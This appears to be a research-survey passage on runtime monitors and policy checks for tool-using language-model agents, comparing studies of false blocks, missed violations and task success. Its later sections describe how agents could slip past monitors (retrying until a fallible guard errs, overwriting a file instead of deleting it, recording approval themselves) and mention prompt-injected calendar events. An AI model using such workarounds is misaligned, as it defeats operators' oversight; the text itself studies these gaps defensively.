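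Yu and colleagues' system, VeriGuard, goes further and proves that generated code satisfies a formal contract. Somebody still has to translate the policy into that contract, and a mistake in the translation would lead to a valid proof about the wrong rule. Yu and colleagues' check for deadlocks, which caught the ban on authenticating before authentication, examines one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

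Replaying past traces against a rule can reveal that it blocks ordinary work. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced the opposite rule, which banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but it refused 47 of 49 payment requests in recorded successful runs, above the 90% threshold at which Yu and colleagues flag a rule.

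Smaller errors can stay below that level. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows passengers to upgrade their cabin. The compiled rule blocked both, and replay did not flag it. Replay also provides no evidence about situations that never came up, such as a call that no successful run contains.

Edge-case tests can cover those situations. The last column of the refund table gives six of them, and the policy's owner should decide the right answer to each before anybody runs the rules. If the same language model writes the rules and the tests, it may misread the policy the same way in both. In the access control study, the Policy Machine answered all 390 test requests as expected, but the expected answers came from the compiled rules. The test checked whether the program applied those rules correctly, not whether they matched the original sentences.

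Comparing two sets of rules has a similar weakness. On recorded airline runs, the hand-written rules agreed with all 228 refusals by the compiled ones, because both sets made the same error in blocking cabin upgrades. Yu and colleagues found the error only when they checked individual refusals against the policy text and identified four false blocks. Reviewers can't find missed violations in reports of blocked calls, so they also need to sample the calls that the monitor allowed.

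### "Reasonable", "proportionate" and "harmful"

Some written policies use open-textured terms such as "reasonable expense", which are clear in typical cases but have no settled boundary. A $20 taxi fare is reasonable and a $20,000 one is not, but people may disagree about $150. Rule writers can replace such a term with a narrower test or leave the judgement to a person or a language model.

A narrow test avoids the varying verdicts and prompt injections that affect language-model guards, and developers can check it in all the ways described above. Language models also sometimes misjudge even exact terms. In the 160-call audit, the model judged that four bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. Arkin's table of damage limits is a narrow test for "proportionate", but people must set the limits before they know the circumstances.

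Narrow tests can also block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. To decide whether a user had requested a change, Yu and colleagues' monitor searched the user's messages for verbs such as "update" or "pay". It blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" was not on the list. It also allowed the attacker's calendar event because the user had made an unrelated request for an email. A person reading the conversation would probably have judged both cases correctly.

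A language model may handle such wording better, but blocking actions based on its judgement can make an agent perform worse. On one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had a model judge from free text whether a task was due. Enforcing that judgement made a smaller agent perform worse than it did with only the raw transcript, and showing the agent a record of its tasks worked best. But enforcement worked well in their procurement tests, where a model only had to match each request to a listed step and was right on at least 99.7% of turns.

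Designers can combine the approaches by using narrow tests for clear cases and sending the rest to a person. A company might approve expenses up to $50, reject those above $500 and have someone review everything in between. It would still need a rule against splitting one purchase into several small ones. It would also have to pay staff to do the reviews, and if it received 1,000 claims a day with 30% in the middle range, they would have 300 to read each day.

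## What monitors catch and miss in language agents

Even with carefully reviewed rules, a company needs to know how many violations its monitor misses, how many permitted calls it blocks, and whether customers still get their problems solved. Researchers mostly measure these outcomes on simulated tasks, and each set of tasks can measure only some of them.

### What the test beds can score

In τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark that Yu and colleagues used, a language model plays the customer while the agent reads and changes a database under a written policy. A program then compares the database with the state it should have reached. If the policy forbids a cancellation and the agent cancels anyway, the run fails. But an agent that skips a required confirmation and then makes the right change still passes, so the score is a poor measure of compliance with procedural rules.

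AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injections in banking, travel, office work and Slack, a workplace chat program. It records every tool call, whether the agent finished the user's task, and whether it carried out the attacker's. Researchers can use these records to measure both the attacks a monitor misses and the legitimate actions it blocks. However, each run has only one user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve actions the agent proposes later. A rule that requires approval for payments will therefore flag every payment, including legitimate ones.

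STAC contains 483 recorded attacks in which a series of ordinary-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. It includes no ordinary tasks, so it cannot be used to measure how often a monitor blocks permitted calls.

### Checks that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking some of an agent's actions increased task success on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, whether or not the policy allows it. When gpt-4o-mini, a small model, was the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

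The researchers added four checks, each a short program that reads the database before the agent changes it. The checks cover cancellations, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent has not read. If a check rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can continue.

Over 250 runs per condition, the checks raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The checks also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

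The gain is easiest to understand in tasks where the agent should refuse, because blocking a forbidden cancellation leaves the booking in its correct final state. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks solved this task in 16 of 16 runs, because the cancellation check reads the facts from the database. Agents without them solved it at most once in 16. Across the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

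Reddy and colleagues then compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the block as false if the solution included the same call.

| Check | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record? | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Are the baggage charges right? | 42 | 2 | 40 |
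| Does the passenger count stay the same? | 9 | 9 | 0 |

One in five of these blocks was false, and the baggage check was almost always wrong. An operator who looked only at the higher success rate would not have noticed these errors.

The researchers attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation check, but their removal test supports this only weakly. Removing that check from a set of five lowered success by just 2 points, and removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. Success rose even when they removed the passenger check, which had made no false blocks, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

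The more capable gpt-5.2 also did better with the four checks, rising from 61.2% to 71.6% over 250 runs per condition. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has repeated the test. The researchers wrote the checks from the same policy that governs the test tasks and did not try them on new tasks. They also did not test whether the explanation sent to the agent would have helped without the block.

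### Gates that made no clear difference

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a different result, based on 2,160 runs of gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from the same benchmark. Without a gate, the agents made a change when the task called for none in 19.3% of the airline runs and 0.8% of the retail runs. The full set of gates did not significantly reduce such changes for either model in either domain. The clearest drop was for gpt-4.1-mini on airline tasks, from 31 to 24 runs out of 150.

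Unlike the short programs above, Im's gates use a language model, which reads a digest of the conversation and judges whether the evidence supports the proposed change. If the model rejects the change, the agent can revise the call up to twice. If no revision passes, the system blocks the call, ends the conversation and transfers the customer to a human.

In one retail run, the verifying model rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, but the digest kept only the first 800 characters. In another run, the digest left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% of airline results.

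This may explain why the retail results tended to get worse. With gpt-4.1 as the agent, the gates turned 17 correct outcomes into failures and 4 failures into correct outcomes. An outcome counted as correct here if the agent made a change when the task called for one and made none otherwise. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and Im did not measure how much of it came from the shortened digest.

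### The developers' own figures

Developers of other monitors have also published results. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, which checks calls while the model generates them, on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of the original τ-bench. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. He and colleagues tested Soteria, which verifies a plan before the agent acts, on 207 tasks with four models. Both figures for AgentSpec come from developers of competing monitors, who wrote or derived the rules AgentSpec used. Neither comparison includes ShieldAgent. A dash marks a cell with no comparable figure.

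| Monitor | Violations stopped | False blocks | Task success | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, with the model Qwen3-32B | Compliant retail runs rose from 38% to 100% | – | Retail: 26% to 53%. Airline: 17% to 36% | 480 seconds per task, against 333 without a monitor |
| AgentSpec, tested by Kamath and colleagues with the same model | Compliant retail runs rose from 38% to 84% | – | Retail: 26% to 37%. Airline: 17% to 39% | 409 seconds per task, against 333 |
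| AgentSpec, tested by Li and colleagues | 34 of 72 | 12 of 80 permitted runs | – | – |
| VIGIL | 69 of 72 | 8 of 80 permitted runs | – | 4.4 seconds per run |
| Soteria | 100% of runs compliant, against at most 93% for rival methods | – | 4.7 to 43.9 points above the best rival | – |

He and colleagues define compliance by the same formal rules that Soteria enforces, and Kamath and colleagues seem to do the same. A score of 100% then shows that the monitor applied its rules, but not that those rules match the written policy. A monitor could score 100% while enforcing the gift card rule that checks only a payment method's name.

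AgentSpec's two results differ partly because the two groups chose different runs. Li and colleagues selected violations that depend on earlier steps, the kind they built VIGIL to detect. They also tested both monitors on 629 cases from AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation. AgentSpec caught 290 of 300 violations and raised false alarms on 41 permitted runs, while VIGIL caught 298 and raised false alarms on 35.

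Agent-C helped stronger models less in ordinary work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail success rose from 76.5% to 80.5% and airline success from 42.0% to 43.5%. The monitor made a much larger difference when the simulated customer tried to get something forbidden. On 17 such retail tasks, the model without a monitor complied with the policy in 23.5% of runs and completed the harmful request in 29.4%. With Agent-C, compliance rose to 100% and completion of harmful requests fell to 0%.

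Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that companies publish for agents. They replaced outside programs with harmless stand-ins. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. In one run, the agent was instructed to stop if the installed version of a program was out of date, but it carried on after its version check failed.

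### Why the findings on task success differ

The accuracy of the check matters most. Reddy and colleagues' programs read the relevant database record, while Im's verifying model read an incomplete copy of the conversation. Im's result therefore doesn't show that database checks are ineffective.

A monitor also helps only if there are violations left to prevent. Retail tools in τ²-bench already refuse many forbidden calls, so a monitor can add little there except false blocks. When Reddy and colleagues tested their method on eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with the checks and 40 of 64 without them. They traced much of this small loss to a bug that blocked corrected calls. The two studies thus agree about retail but disagree about the airline tasks.

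On those tasks, Im had 150 runs for each model and condition, compared with 250 and then 750 in the other study. Forbidden changes fell from 31 to 24, as expected, but the drop is too small to distinguish from chance. The finding of "no significant effect" therefore does not rule out a modest benefit.

The score also depends on what happens after a block. An agent that is told why it was blocked and continues may still help the customer. If the system ends the conversation instead, every false block that the agent can't resolve becomes a failed task.

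Finally, researchers define success differently. Kamath and colleagues count a task only if the agent both completed it and obeyed the policy. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those 60, for a score of 40. If a monitor prevents every violation and the agent completes 55 tasks, its score rises to 55, even though it completed five fewer tasks. This is an improvement if the violations were serious, but it is not evidence that the monitor helps agents complete more tasks.

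### Replaying attacks without an agent

Testing a monitor on recorded attacks takes less work, since nobody has to run an agent. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed runs from AgentDojo and STAC through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against temporal rules. Their five general rules require an agent to have approval before it destroys something, turns off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device's settings.

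The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo (70.1%) and 347 of the 483 attacks in STAC (71.8%). They also flagged 36 of 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs.

The false alarms are so frequent because AgentDojo contains no approvals. Without them, the temporal rules work only as a list of suspicious actions and cannot distinguish paying a supplier from paying a thief. Kekatos and colleagues therefore tried a narrower rule for banking, which flags a payment only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's records. Compared with the general payment rule, it reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 ordinary runs, but it also caught a smaller share of successful attacks (70.0%, down from 79.2%).

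A flag also has to come early enough to stop the harmful call. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a general rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. A monitor that checks each call before it runs could have intervened in both cases. But a replay cannot show what the agent would have done after an intervention, so these figures don't measure task success.

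### Gaps, and the cost of closing them

Some actions never reach the monitor as separate calls. In a case that VIGIL missed, a script created an archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the rules required an integrity check in between. The monitor recorded only a single call to run the script. A sandbox that records every file and network operation would show both steps, but someone has to build the sandbox and write labels for low-level events, where "delete the original" may appear only as a change to a directory. Blocking all scripts that the monitor can't inspect is simpler, but it takes away one of the agent's most useful tools.

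A monitor can leave a similar gap when it breaks down. The airline checks let a call through if their code crashes, to avoid false blocks, whereas AgenticRei denies the call. Denial is safer for payments, but during an outage it stops all work that depends on the monitor.

Harm can also build up over several permitted steps. In the VIGIL study, instructions from NVIDIA set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors after its evaluations failed. A rule that limits the number of submissions would stop this, but the monitor would have to keep a complete history, and the rule's author would have to choose a limit that doesn't cut off legitimate retries. Early warning is also difficult. In STAC, the general rules fired before the final call in only 57 of the 483 attacks.

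When several agents share the work, they may cause harm together even though each agent's history looks harmless. If two refund agents each have a limit of $42 per order, a customer might collect $84 for the same order by contacting both. The agents need a shared record and a shared limit, so one agent may have to wait while another finishes its payment. The shared record is also a single point of failure and may expose data that the agents would otherwise keep separate. The studies described here test agents one at a time, so they don't show how often this kind of harm occurs.

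In other cases the call is permitted but its content is harmful, as when an agent emails someone dangerous advice. Kekatos and colleagues applied their general rules to R-Judge, a collection of agent records that includes many such cases. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely separated the two.

A language model can read the content, but it makes mistakes in judging it. Im had models review finished conversations, including 11 in which two human annotators confirmed a forbidden change. When given the policy, gpt-4.1-mini approved all 11. The stronger gpt-5.6 Sol caught all 11 when given the policy, but rejected 40 of 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct. People find this hard too, and the two annotators initially agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of cases. A company can have the agent fill in approved templates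 for routine messages. This restricts the content without anyone having to judge it, but the agent can no longer answer unusual questions in its own words.

A monitor can also miss violations when it relies on the agent for its facts. To test rules about confirmation, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records the customer's approval in the trace. The monitor can verify that the agent called this tool, but not that the customer agreed. A button that lets the customer send approval directly to the monitor's record would be safer, but it would add a step for the customer and require companies to change their customer software. For facts such as the booking time, the monitor can query the company's database, as the airline checks do. It then needs access to that database before each relevant call, and errors in the records can make its checks wrong.

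A monitor may have a fact without a record of where it came from. A payee's account number could come from the bank's records or from a stranger's email. If the monitor treats both sources as equally reliable, an outsider can influence its verdict. Kekatos and colleagues tightened their rule so that it accepts an account number only if a lookup made by the agent returned it. This removed the weakness they had tested without reducing the number of attacks caught or adding false alarms. The stricter rule would not help if the lookup service were compromised.

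The missing details are often easy to record when a call happens. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, the approval it relies on, and the state before and after. When Li and colleagues removed command arguments from VIGIL's record, the share of violations it caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, and false alarms rose from 10% to 16% of permitted runs. But a field for approvals is useful only if the agent asks for approval. In the original τ-bench, where the policy requires confirmation, 52.5% of recorded runs contained an approval before a change to the database, while in STAC only 3 of 483 runs had one before the harmful step.

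### What agents do after a block

An agent that tries again may correct its mistake, but how well it does so depends on what the monitor returns. With the small model Qwen3-8B, Agent-C completed 42.1% of retail tasks when the model rewrote only the faulty part of a call, and 36.5% when it had to generate the whole call again. Every run complied with the rules either way. Rewriting only the faulty part also discarded fewer tokens, about 18 per step instead of 257.

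Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, studied how coding agents correct course after an action is blocked. Before editing a function, for example, an agent may have to read the functions that call it. A language model chooses such conditions for each task, and a program checks them against the record of what the agent has read and run. If a condition isn't met, the system holds the edit and tells the agent what to look at.

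On 500 software repair tasks, this raised success by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across two models and two agent programs, and reduced token use by 1.4% to 12.1%. These conditions concern careful work rather than ethics or law, but the result suggests that blocking an action can help an agent if the block comes with a useful next step.

Other agents keep retrying after a block. In one airline task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same check and failed all five runs. In Im's retail example, retrying could not help because the verifying model never received the missing order status. Limiting attempts and then handing the task to a person at least ends the loop, but it gives staff more work, much of it on false blocks if the check is inaccurate.

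An agent may also look for another action with the same effect. Suppose a monitor stops it from deleting a customer's file. The agent could ask for approval, or it could overwrite the file with an empty one, which a rule about deletion might not cover. Here the agent finds an action that the rule's author overlooked, whereas in the tram example of norm avoidance it brought about a real exception to the rule.

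The company often wants the agent to look for an alternative. For example, an agent that can't give a refund should offer an exchange if the policy allows one. To distinguish acceptable alternatives from workarounds that cause the same harm, the rule has to describe the forbidden effect rather than a particular tool, for instance by protecting a file's contents against any kind of loss. The monitor then needs labels for the effects of every tool that can change a file, and mistakes in those labels will cause new errors.

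Repeated attempts are a particular problem for guards that make random errors. If a guard wrongly allows 5% of forbidden calls, and its errors are independent, an agent that makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of getting one through. A deterministic rule gives the same answer to the same call, although the agent can still vary the call. Detailed explanations can also help an agent get past the monitor. "No approval on record" is a helpful message if only the customer can supply the approval, but an agent that can record the approval itself may respond by doing so. Operators can reduce both risks by reviewing runs in which a call went through after the monitor had blocked several similar ones.
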